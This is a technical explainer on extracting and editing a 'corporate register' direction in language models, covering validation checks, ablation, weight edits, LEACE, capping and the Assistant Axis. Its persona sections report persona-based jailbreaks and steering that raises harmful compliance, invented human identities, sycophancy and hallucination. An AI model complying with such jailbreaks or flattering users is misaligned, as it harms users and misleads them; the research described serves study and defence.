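**Held-out pairs.** Next, the developer projects replies from unused pairs onto the direction and computes the AUROC. The pairs must be new because, with 4,096 coordinates and 400 replies, a linear probe can almost always separate the replies perfectly even if the labels are random. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, requires two controls that are also useful here. The first is to repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. The second is to train the best possible classifier on surface differences between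 the two sets. For register, that classifier should use only features the developer wants to rule out, such as length and layout. If it also separates the replies, a high AUROC is not evidence of a register direction.

**New topics.** A direction computed from texts about bookcase deliveries and ferns should also separate corporate from plain explanations of Python errors. To check this, the developer can leave out one subject at a time, compute the direction from the others, and test it on the missing one. Comparisons between directions can also depend on whether the texts used for probing and steering match. In Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts matched.

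**Steering.** Finally, the developer adds the direction while the model writes, and a judge who doesn't know which replies were steered scores the register of each one. A positive push should make plain replies more corporate, and a negative push should make corporate replies less so. Both effects should grow with the strength of the push over some range. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used positive and negative pushes of one, two and three standard deviations, which is a reasonable starting point. Random directions of the same length should have no comparable effect. If positive and negative pushes move the score the same way, they are probably just disturbing the model. The developer should repeat the test on several subjects and read individual replies, because steering can work on average and still have the opposite effect on some prompts.

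### Why a perfect classifier may fail to steer

The topic example showed one reason a direction can detect something well but control it poorly. Another is that later layers may not use the information it detects. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But steering with the difference in means made the model refuse fewer questions and make up more answers, which was the opposite of the intended effect.

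They had more success with directions taken from the matrix that turns the last activation into word scores. One of these directions favours words that open a refusal over words that open an answer. Its cosine with the difference in means was −0.06, little more than chance. They also built a second detector that separated the questions almost perfectly, yet its cosine with the first was only 0.11. Many directions can therefore classify the same examples, and a perfect score doesn't show which of them, if any, will change the output.

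A low cosine between a detector and a control doesn't show that steering will fail, either. When asked for JSON, a data format, the same model always wrapped it in markdown code markers. A direction between the two possible opening tokens both detected this behavior and removed it every time, while none of 100 random directions did. A direction computed from activations with and without the markers was almost at right angles to the one that worked. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine can't be used to test whether a behavior can be steered.

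Comparing register to the hallucination case is harsh, because the hallucination contrast was between two kinds of question when the developer wanted two kinds of answer. Corporate and plain replies do differ in register, which is what the developer wants to change. But the model only reads those replies during extraction, so the direction that separates them may not be one it uses to write. Of the four checks, only the steering test can settle this.

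### One voice or several directions

A direction that passes all four checks may still be too simple for the goal. "Less corporate" could plausibly be one direction, but "authentic voice" involves tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and more. Tran and colleagues studied how such aspects combine by contrasting an author's text with paraphrases that each reverse one aspect.

In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 15 author profiles, every pair of aspect directions had a clearly positive cosine. Tran and colleagues treated the first principal component as the part the aspects share and subtracted it from each direction. The remainders had 63% of the original length on average, from 36% for tone to 83% for figurative language. A direction that keeps 63% of its length had a cosine of √(1 − 0.63²), or about 0.78, with the shared component before the subtraction.

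After the subtraction, 60% of the pairs had negative cosines, which Tran and colleagues interpret as conflict between aspects. The subtraction itself would produce some negative cosines in any dataset, because removing what several vectors have in common leaves remainders that roughly cancel out.

Their steering tests are better evidence. They scored each output by how closely its style, as represented by a separate model, matched the target author's. The shared component alone scored 0.27. Adding the remainders raised this to 0.34, subtracting them lowered it to 0.15, and the remainders alone scored −0.17. So the remainders carry some of the author's style, but they improve the match only when added to the shared component.

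This is why simple averaging can fail. If two aspects have directions (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), their average is (1, 0), which keeps the shared part and cancels the rest. Tran and colleagues instead gave more weight to large coordinates and to aspects that agreed with the others. With four aspects, their method scored 0.485 and the plain average scored 0.442, which was lower than figurative language alone (0.463). But the two methods tied with three aspects, and the plain average was slightly ahead with all seven, at 0.396 against 0.388.

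The evidence against using a single direction is also stronger in some models than in others. On Reddit posts, the four-aspect method scored 0.676 in Llama (on a different scale, from 0 to 1), while one direction computed from the author's text and a neutral version scored 0.552. In Qwen3-4B, the single direction did nearly as well as the four-aspect method, scoring 0.655 compared with 0.678.

Tran and colleagues expected that using several aspects would help less with formality, which they regard as a single attribute. In Llama, it made little difference when turning informal text formal (0.568 against 0.563). When turning formal text informal, which is closer to what the developer wants, the four-aspect method scored 0.772 and the single direction 0.457, but similarity in meaning to the source fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Bad writing can also get a high style score. In one of their sample outputs,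 "untouchable" became "UNTACHOOL".

Tran and colleagues computed the shared component separately for each author's profile and report no test of whether different authors' components point the same way. A direction from corporate prose to the writing of hundreds of people would keep whatever those people have in common, perhaps contractions and the first person, and average out most of their personal habits. The developer can reasonably try to remove corporate register with one direction, but that direction is unlikely to supply a voice. Several directions computed from a particular person's writing are more likely to capture that person's voice, at least in English, the main language of these experiments.

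## Ways to edit a model along a direction

A developer who has a direction v for corporate register can add a multiple of v to the model's activations, remove the part of the activations that lies along v (ablation), edit the weights that write along v, or cap the activations' projection onto v. The table shows the result of each operation on the same two vectors. It uses v = (0.67, 0.33, 0.67), the direction from the three pairs above. The average corporate reply had a projection of 6 onto this direction, and the average plain reply had a projection of 3.

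| Operation | Formula | Corporate vector (5, 0, 4), projection 6 | Plain vector (1, 1, 3), projection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = −3 | h' = h + αv | (3, −1, 2), projection 3 | (−1, 0, 1), projection 0 |
| Ablation | h' = h − v(v·h) | (1, −2, 0), projection 0 | (−1, 0, 1), projection 0 |
| Weight edit, α = 1 | W' = W − αvvᵀW | (1, −2, 0), projection 0 | (−1, 0, 1), projection 0 |
| Capping at 4.5 | h' = h − v × max(v·h − 4.5, 0) | (4, −0.5, 3), projection 4.5 | (1, 1, 3), projection 3 |

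Adding a multiple of the direction v shifts every activation by the same amount. Subtracting 3v brings the corporate vector's projection to the usual value for plain replies, but it also lowers the plain vector's projection to 0, well below that value.

Ablation subtracts the whole projection, whatever its size, so both vectors end with a projection of 0. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) adds a strength β to the formula, which becomes h' = h − βv(v·h). Setting β to 0.5 removes half the projection, 1 removes all of it, and 2 reverses its sign, so a projection of 6 becomes −6.

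Capping changes an activation only when its projection leaves a set range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced it to keep models close to their default persona, so they set a minimum, τ:

h' = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

Replacing min with max gives the ceiling in the table, which a developer would want for reducing corporate register. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in a large collection of replies and had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect.

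In a weight edit, W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, and the vectors in the table are what it writes. If W writes Wx for some input x, the edited matrix writes Wx − αv(v·Wx). The projection of the new output is therefore

v·W'x = (1 − α)(v·Wx)

With α = 1, the matrix's output has no component along v. With α above 1, the projection onto v changes sign, so α = 1.3 turns a projection of 6 into −1.8. Replacing the minus sign with a plus multiplies the projection by 1 + α. Xu and Sheng (2026) used both signs in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* and found that the best α for eight styles lay between 1.1 and 1.4.

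The plus sign can only amplify what a matrix already writes along the direction. With α = 1, it turns a component of 6 into 12, leaves 0 at 0, and turns −2 into −4. Negative components could easily cause trouble, because the difference in means guarantees only that corporate replies have a higher average projection than plain ones. If the averages were 1 and −2, the plus sign would push most plain replies further from corporate prose. Addition avoids this because it moves every activation the same way.

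### When a weight edit equals ablation

The residual stream is a sum, so if the developer edits everything that writes to it with α = 1, each term has a projection of 0 onto v, and so does the whole stream. The model then produces the same text as if the developer had ablated its activations along v after every write. Editing a single matrix in layer 15 is much weaker than ablating the stream there, because the stream still contains what earlier layers wrote along v.

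The residual stream is a sum that includes each token's starting vector from the model's embedding table. Xu and Sheng describe editing the layers' output matrices, but a word such as "pursuant" could still bring a corporate component into the stream from the embedding table. Matching ablation exactly therefore also requires removing the component along v from each embedding.

Some layers also add a constant vector, the bias b, after multiplying by W. If b has a projection of 2 on v, the layer still adds 2 along v to every token's activation after the developer has edited W. The developer can remove this with the same subtraction, b' = b − v(v·b).

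Normalisation can restore part of the direction that an edit removes. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a model that normalises the input to each sublayer (its attention heads or its MLP) and adds the output straight to the stream. Other models, including Google's Gemma 2, normalise the output too. Normalising divides the vector by a measure of its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The division leaves a projection of 0 unchanged, but the multiplication may not. With multipliers of 2, 1 and 1, the edited output (1, −2, 0) becomes (2, −2, 0), whose projection onto v is 0.67. To prevent this, the developer can multiply v by the same numbers, rescale it to length 1, and remove that direction from W instead.

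Even when these conditions hold, the two methods give the same result only at full strength. Suppose a token starts with a projection of 8 onto v and no later layer adds anything along v. Halving the stream's projection after each of three layers reduces it to 1. Editing every matrix and the embedding table with α = 0.5 reduces it only to 4, because each contribution passes through only one edited matrix. A strength tuned for one method therefore can't simply be reused for the other.

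### Why zero is not neutral

Ablation sets the projection to 0 to remove the style, but in the worked example plain replies average 3, and neither kind of reply has a projection near 0. Later layers in an ablated model would therefore receive values that rarely occurred in training, which could damage the text even if v contained only register.

The remedy is to set the projection to a usual value m:

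h' = h − v(v·h − m)

This edit is affine, meaning it multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant. With m = 3, the corporate vector becomes (3, −1, 2) and the plain one doesn't change. A developer can make this edit permanent too, because the constant can be added to a layer's bias.

Affine edits still leave open how to measure the register in an activation. In the earlier model, the first coordinate held register plus topic and the second held topic alone. An activation with register 1 and topic 2 is therefore (3, 2), and the difference in means is (1, 0). If the average activation is (0, 0), setting the first coordinate to its average gives (0, 2), which removes the register but also erases the topic from that coordinate. Subtracting only the register would give (2, 2).

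Least-squares concept erasure does this automatically. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about a class, on the usual measures of loss, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. It then derives the affine edit that equalises the averages with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − Δ × (a·(h − μ)) / (a·Δ), where a = Σ⁻¹Δ

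Here Δ is the difference in means, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The vector a points along the best linear detector. LEACE uses this detector to measure how much register is present, then removes it by moving the activation along Δ. In the example, a points along (1, −1), so the reading at (3, 2) is 3 − 2 = 1, and LEACE moves the activation to (2, 2).

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE reduces to ordinary ablation when activations average 0, have equal variance in every direction and have no correlations between coordinates. Activations in the example and in real models violate these assumptions. LEACE moves both class averages to the overall average, a register halfway between corporate and plain. Replacing μ with the average of the plain replies would suit the developer better, because it moves the corporate average onto the plain one.

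After erasure, a non-linear classifier may still recover the register, and so may the model's later layers, which are non-linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can still rank examples of one class above the other, as measured by AUROC, after the two classes' averages become equal. Erasing at one layer also changes the activations that later layers receive, so a developer who wants to erase register at every layer has to fit the edits in order, computing each one from activations that already include the earlier edits.

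The evidence that LEACE does less damage comes from erasing part of speech rather than style. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the bits the model needed to predict each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73. A similar eraser without the constant shift or the correction for correlations raised the figure to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting text requires distinguishing nouns from verbs, so some damage was inevitable. The gap between the two erasers is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the constant shift or the correction for correlations mattered more.

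### What each operation puts at risk

Addition can harm capability at every token, including tokens in code or arithmetic that carry no register. With the earlier cosine of 0.6 between formality and careful arithmetic, subtracting 3v lowers the arithmetic reading by 1.8 at every token. Ablation lowers it by 0.6 times the token's own projection, which is a larger drop than addition causes for strongly corporate tokens and a smaller one for tokens near 0. A ceiling leaves most tokens unchanged if the developer sets it high enough. But if the model writes its mathematical working in formal prose, those tokens may be the ones that exceed the ceiling.

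The developer also has to decide whether to apply the edit to the prompt tokens as well as the reply tokens. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a persona direction at every token of both, and Lu and colleagues also steered at every position. Editing the prompt tokens changes how the model represents the user's numbers and instructions. Steering only the generated tokens avoids this, but a weight edit affects both because the same matrices process them.

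Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, argue for multiplying a style's projection by a factor β instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If the prompt has already produced a strong projection, a fixed addition changes it by only a small percentage, whereas multiplication has the same relative effect at any strength. They tested this on answers to competition mathematics problems, with the style already requested in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, scaling lowered a measure of emoji use by 54% or raised it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for adding the difference in means. Addition did about as well as scaling for writing in capitals in the same model.

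These results don't isolate the effect of scaling, because Malik and ElSherief scaled several directions but added only one, although they matched the size of the edits. They found those directions by repeatedly training a classifier and removing the direction it used, which can remove far more than the style. In a part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE*, this procedure removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. The emoji directions also lost 77% of their range of control when moved from mathematics to general instructions. A test on commas was more encouraging, since reversing a "no commas" instruction reduced compliance with it by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions in the same prompts stayed within 8% of its original level.

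A developer can switch off an activation edit between requests, and Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility among the main advantages of steering over retraining. A weight edit affects every user of the edited model. If α isn't 1, the developer can undo the edit, up to rounding error, by multiplying the edited matrix by I + (α/(1 − α))vvᵀ. If α = 1, the edit removes the matrix's output along v, and only a saved copy of the original weights can restore it. But the edited model runs at full speed in ordinary software, whereas activation edits, as Sun and colleagues point out, don't fit easily into systems built for a fixed sequence of operations.

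Weight edits can also target individual components. Sun and colleagues looked for the simplest change to one attention head or MLP neuron that would alter its output only along v, and alter it most on inputs where the component already writes most along v. The solution has the same form as the weight edit above, but with a separate strength for each component. They set that strength from the cosine between v and the component's average output, and left the component unchanged if the cosine was too close to 0. If v points towards plain prose, the edit strengthens components that usually write towards it and weakens those that usually write against it. Sun and colleagues didn't test register. In their closest result, the edits shortened a model's reasoning by 12.2% more than the best steering method did at the same task performance.

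### Edits that act only in some contexts

Capping already depends on the activation, and Lu and colleagues describe it as a form of conditional steering. More generally, a developer can multiply an added direction by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1:

h' = h + α g(h) v

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses CAST for comparison, a method that steers the model only when the activation's cosine with a separate "condition" direction exceeds a threshold. For example, the condition could be customer email, so that the model's style changes there but not in code. Another method, DSAS, scales the steering by the output of a probe, so the model is steered more when the unwanted behaviour is stronger.

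*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds gates for individual coordinates. It steers a coordinate only if the coordinate's values reliably separate unwanted from wanted text, and only while its current value is more typical of unwanted text. The push no longer points exactly along v, because the gates remove some of its coordinates.

In a test on toxic text, Gemma-3 4B produced toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the coordinate gates reduced it to 0.48% with the same limit on lost capability. I would expect a smaller gain for register. Toxicity is rare, so its gate can stay closed for most text, but a register gate would be open almost all the time in a model that writes everything like a press release. A gate that turns steering off for code or mathematics seems more useful, though it would leave those answers in corporate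 prose.

### Edits that leave chosen inputs alone

A developer can build the protection into the edit itself, instead of detecting the inputs that need it. *AlphaSteer* (2025), designed as a safety defence, replaces the fixed push with one that depends on the activation h: h' = h + λMh. M is a matrix chosen so that Mh is 0 for a set of protected inputs. For example, suppose every protected activation has a third coordinate of 0. If Mh depends only on that coordinate, the edit can move a corporate email at (4, 0, 3) without moving a mathematics problem at (4, 1, 0).

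Real inputs rarely leave a dimension entirely unused. If the protected set contains 4,096 linearly independent activations, they span a 4,096-dimensional stream, and the only exact solution is M = 0. The method can still use directions in which the protected inputs barely vary, but the protected activations then change slightly. For style, the larger difficulty is that protecting a mathematics problem also protects its corporate wording, while the developer wants to preserve only the calculation and change how the answer sounds.

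SPLINCE, an extension of LEACE, comes closer to this. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, it erases one feature while preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. The developer might erase register and preserve whatever distinguishes correct working from incorrect. SPLINCE protects only the activations' linear relationship with that label. It can't work if the activations' covariance with the feature and their covariance with the label lie along the same direction, because the edit would have to both remove and preserve that direction.

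Gaintseva and colleagues developed MidSteer, which uses the smallest affine change that gives activations the relationship to one concept that they previously had to another. In the worked example, reflecting projections about their midpoint of 4.5 turns a corporate 6 into a plain 3, but also a plain 3 into a corporate 6. Unlike reflection, MidSteer can convert in one direction only, as long as the data includes text that belongs to neither class. If every example is either corporate or plain, its formula reduces to the same kind of two-way swap, so the developer should include plenty of other text when estimating the covariances.

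In a test of MidSteer, Llama-2-7B-chat was steered from toxicity towards helpfulness while another model scored, out of 10, how well the outputs kept four unrelated concepts: sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics. The average score was 8.46 before steering. At strength 5, it fell to 3.11 with the plain formula but was 8.48 with MidSteer. At strength 3, the plain formula still scored 8.45, so the damage appeared only under a stronger push, and the same strength doesn't mean an equally large push in both methods. A two-way version based on LEACE also kept the score at 8.47, which suggests that most of the protection came from correcting for the average and the correlations. For mathematics, the score measures whether it is present in the output, which is a much easier test than whether the answers are right.

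## The default assistant persona as a direction

A direction computed from corporate and plain replies may also contain part of the model's persona. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful AI assistant. If the model represents that assistant as a sort of consultant, making its replies less corporate could also make it less like an assistant. The main evidence on this comes from Lu and colleagues, who introduced capping in the same January 2026 study. They looked for a direction that separates a model's default persona from the other characters it can play.

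### From 275 roles to one axis

The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers wrote 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under all five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1-mini then classified each answer as fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character.

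For each role, they averaged the middle layer's activations over the answer tokens, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. For the default persona, they collected another 1,200 answers to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself."

They then subtracted the average role vector from each role vector and ran PCA on the results. Four components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. That is few components for hundreds of characters in a space with thousands of dimensions. In ordinary chat replies, however, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' content and sentence structure.

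The first component was very similar in all three models. To compare two models, Lu and colleagues took the cosine between each role's vector and the component in each model, then correlated the two lists of cosines. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants had high values on this component, while bards, ghosts and leviathans had low ones. The second component matched well between Qwen and Llama (0.89) but not between either of them and Gemma (below 0.61).

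The default persona sat almost at the end of the first component, only 3% of the roles' range from the edge. On the next nine components it was 27 to 50% of the range from the nearer edge. The first component therefore seems to measure how much a character resembles the default assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis to measure this more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of default answers − average of the fully in-character role vectors

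The direction for the default assistant persona is a difference in means. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer, so at least half of its squared length lies along that component. The paper recommends the difference in means over PCA because the first component might represent something else in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default persona wasn't at either end of the first component.

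A developer may not need all 275 roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the English axis for Qwen from 30 roles and 50 questions, and its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964. But a direction that is easy to reproduce can still contain several features. The procedure used the same questions for the default and in-character answers but didn't match the answers for length or layout, so the axis may include the assistant's usual formatting. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't claim it is the only direction for the assistant.

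### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering with it at a middle layer. They picked 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, because an unsteered model usually adopts these roles while still calling itself an AI. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?"

Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. When told to act as a debugger, the steered model identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical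 prose, whatever the question.

The safety test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, but to only 0.5 to 4.5% of the questions when asked without the character. Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers. The models usually gave a harmless answer instead, and refusals rose only slightly. Steering away from the assistant end made harmful answers slightly more common, until the steering was strong enough to degrade the text.

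If a direction for corporate style overlaps with the Assistant Axis, subtracting it to edit the model's style could also make the model invent a life story or comply with more jailbreaks. Tests of register or arithmetic would not detect either change.

### The axis before assistant training

Part of the axis seems to come from the text used in pretraining, before a model is trained as an assistant. A base model has had only pretraining, so it continues a text instead of answering a user. Lu and colleagues added axes from chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

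Pushing towards the assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive or professional speakers, and far fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that assistant training adds associations such as being an AI.

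They also ran base Gemma on the chat model's answers and computed role vectors from its activations. Each vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the chat model's vector for the same role. This is weaker evidence than the steering result, because both models processed the same text. It shows that the two models represent the characters in a text similarly, but the base model might still write those characters differently.

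### Does the axis include corporate register?

Engineer, analyst, evaluator and consultant roles lie towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Anthropic's summary of the study describes that end as "helpful, professional human archetypes". People in these jobs write a lot of corporate prose, so a contrast between corporate and authentic writing may capture part of the axis. This is an inference, since no published study seems to have measured the overlap.

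Some of the steered answers support it. When Qwen played a cyberbully and a user asked how to influence opinions about people's looks, steering towards the assistant end produced advice to "foster a culture of inclusivity and respect". When it played a hacker, the steered answer recommended following company policies. Both answers read like a staff handbook. But Lu and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the method, and vague official prose is also an easy way to avoid answering a harmful question.

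Yoo and colleagues provide less selective evidence. They computed 31 axes, one per language, and estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" for 26 of them. Those words sound fairly corporate, although doctors and teachers also make recommendations.

However, moving away from the assistant end of Qwen's axis might not make a reply more like the plain note about the late bookcase. The note is transparent and grounded, and both traits are among those nearest the assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" are among those at the far end. In Gemma, the second principal component has chefs, bartenders and podcasters at one end and theorists and summarisers at the other. Lu and colleagues interpreted it as running from informal to systematic after looking at lists of roles, but didn't test that interpretation by steering.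 Principal components are at right angles to one another, so formality in Gemma may be largely separate from resemblance to the assistant.

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in which another model played the user, then grouped the user's messages by how they affected the next answer's position on the axis. Requests for a particular author's voice led to answers far from the assistant end. Requests to edit a draft kept the model near that end, including one that called an option "too buzzwordy" and asked for something more concrete. Removing jargon may therefore leave the persona unchanged, even though writing as a particular person changes it.

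The simulated conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI, with 100 conversations per topic and up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis throughout the coding conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy and philosophy. If the corporate direction shares a component with the axis, ablating that direction would probably remove a large projection from answers about code, where the developer least wants a change.

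A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the content of the latest message, which explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous answer. Practical questions also brought Qwen back towards the assistant end after a jailbreak. The persona may be less stable in longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in behaviour that depends on identity or register.

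To test the inference, a developer needs examples that vary register and persona separately. The model could answer the honey problem in corporate and plain prose as an AI assistant, then in both registers as a beekeeper. Here are two results that such a test might give for the average projection onto the Assistant Axis:

| Reply | If the axis includes register | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, corporate | 9 | 8 |
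| Assistant, plain | 7 | 8 |
| Beekeeper, corporate | 4 | 3 |
| Beekeeper, plain | 2 | 3 |

In the middle column, changing the register moves the projection by 2 and changing the persona moves it by 5. In the last column, only changing the persona has an effect. A real experiment would need many problems and several characters, with replies matched for length and layout.

The developer should also steer. Let r be the corporate direction, computed with the persona held fixed, and let a be the Assistant Axis at the same layer, scaled to length 1. The part of r at right angles to the axis is

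r' = r − a(a·r)

If the cosine between r and a is 0.5, a quarter of r's squared length lies along the axis. The developer rescales r' to the length of r, steers with each, and compares register, answers to "Who are you?" and responses to jailbreaks. If r' changes register as well as r does and affects persona less, it is the better direction. If r' hardly changes register, r probably changed register by changing the persona.

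A change in behaviour can accompany a shift along the axis without depending on it, so measuring projections alone could mislead. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of Qwen that had acquired different beliefs about AI users through further training. All of them had moved away from the assistant end, but capping their activations with Lu and colleagues' published settings left those beliefs essentially unchanged.

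### Capping and the four benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen and Llama by setting a floor on the projections. To choose the floor, they collected 912,000 answers in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. They also varied which layers they capped. The best setting in both models was the 25th percentile, applied to layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

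With these settings, harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%). Lu and colleagues report no loss of capability on four benchmarks: IFEval (541 problems), MMLU-Pro (a sample of 1,400), GSM8K (a sample of 1,000) and EQ-Bench (171 questions on emotional intelligence). They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken social skills. Some settings slightly raised some scores.

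This is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks and looked for the best trade-off between that total and harm. The result therefore probably slightly overstates how well the settings work, and a gain on one benchmark could have offset a loss on another. They also tried the chosen settings on several long conversations, but they checked those for harmful behaviour, not capability.

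Small losses would be hard to detect because, at 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or about 1 percentage point. When Lu and colleagues switched to a faster program for running models, scores were consistently 2 to 3% worse. A developer who ran the original model in one program and the edited model in the other could easily mistake that difference for damage from the edit.

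Lu and colleagues ran no coding or multilingual tests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) shows why omitting coding is serious, though for a different steering method, which barely affected MMLU and GSM8K but lowered pass rates on coding and on tool calling, where the model has to issue correct commands to other software. Yoo and colleagues later compared the English axis with those of 30 other languages and found that the cosine similarities ranged from 0.378 to 0.911 and that the English thresholds didn't transfer. Lu and colleagues also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, and neither of the other models had reasoning training, so the results don't cover long chains of reasoning.

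Capping also moves the model in the wrong direction for a developer who wants less corporate prose, because it keeps the model close to the assistant end of the axis. Benchmark questions are mostly bounded tasks, which already keep it there. The average default answer lies close to the floor, so capping probably moves some benchmark answers, but usually not far. That alone could explain why the scores held up. Subtracting a corporate direction that overlaps with the axis would push answers away from the assistant end. Lu and colleagues tested how steering that way affects identity and harm, but not how it affects benchmark scores.

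### Traits that the default persona excludes

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi found evidence that some parts of a persona respond to steering much more than others. They computed persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits described clinicians, primary-school teachers, AI agents and personalities in general. They added each vector at several layers, at up to 2.5 times its original length, and had a model score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait.

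A trait counted as natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and full-strength steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. The remaining traits counted as intractable, including those for which the model refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector.

All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering towards them added an average of 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss. The largest gains were on traits that the default persona mostly leaves out:

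| Model | Largest gains | Smallest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hyperbolic (42.3), impolite (40.8), protocol-rigid (39.3), hallucinating (38.6) | Respectful (−1.6), dependable (−0.5) |
| gpt-oss-20b | Hyperbolic (45.5), creative or playful (39.8), excessive validation (35.0), sycophantic (32.7) | Humorous (−27.4), emotional containment (−15.4) |

The scale produces part of this pattern. A trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, and no natural trait can gain more than 30. The scale can't explain everything, since steering gpt-oss towards humour made it much less humorous. But Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, so some changes may be ones that any vector of that length would cause. gpt-oss-20b judged all the answers, including its own.

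They also didn't systematically steer away from traits, which a developer would need to do to reduce a corporate register that the model uses by default. Steering away from a trait might reduce it a lot even if steering toward it barely increases it. The large gain for "protocol-rigid", the manner of a clinician who works through a checklist, at least suggests that Qwen's default persona isn't as bureaucratic as it could be.

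Steering a model from its corporate voice towards a livelier or blunter one moves it towards traits outside its default. Hyperbole, rudeness and invented facts are among the easiest of these traits to amplify, so a developer should check whether the steered model's statements are accurate, as well as how they sound.

Steering with two such directions at once can also weaken both traits. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, applying both vectors at full strength in the same layer. In 40 pairs, both traits collapsed, scoring more than 20 points below the highest score each had reached alone. All 40 were among the 120 pairs of two steerable traits, not the 51 that included a natural trait. The cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.24 in the pairs that collapsed, 0.13 in those where both traits survived, and −0.02 in those where one suppressed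 the other, so similar directions didn't make two traits easier to combine.

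## Predicting damage from the geometry of directions

Before editing the model, a developer can compute a second direction for a capability such as reasoning and take its cosine with the style direction. This needs only one pass through the model for each example. As in the example of formality and arithmetic, a cosine near 0 suggests that the edit will leave the capability mostly intact, while a large positive or negative cosine suggests that it may cause damage.

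Whether a cosine is large depends on how it compares with the cosines between unrelated directions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, and magnitudes above 0.05 are rare.

This chance level is too low for real activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose the developer shuffled the labels in both datasets and computed two meaningless differences in means. Both would lean towards the directions in which activations vary most, so they would overlap more than random directions do. Their cosine would typically be about 1/√D in size, where D is the effective number of dimensions:

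D = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components

If D is 100, the chance level is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.08 would not be evidence of overlap, even though it looked like five times chance. The developer can measure this level directly by repeating the shuffle many times.

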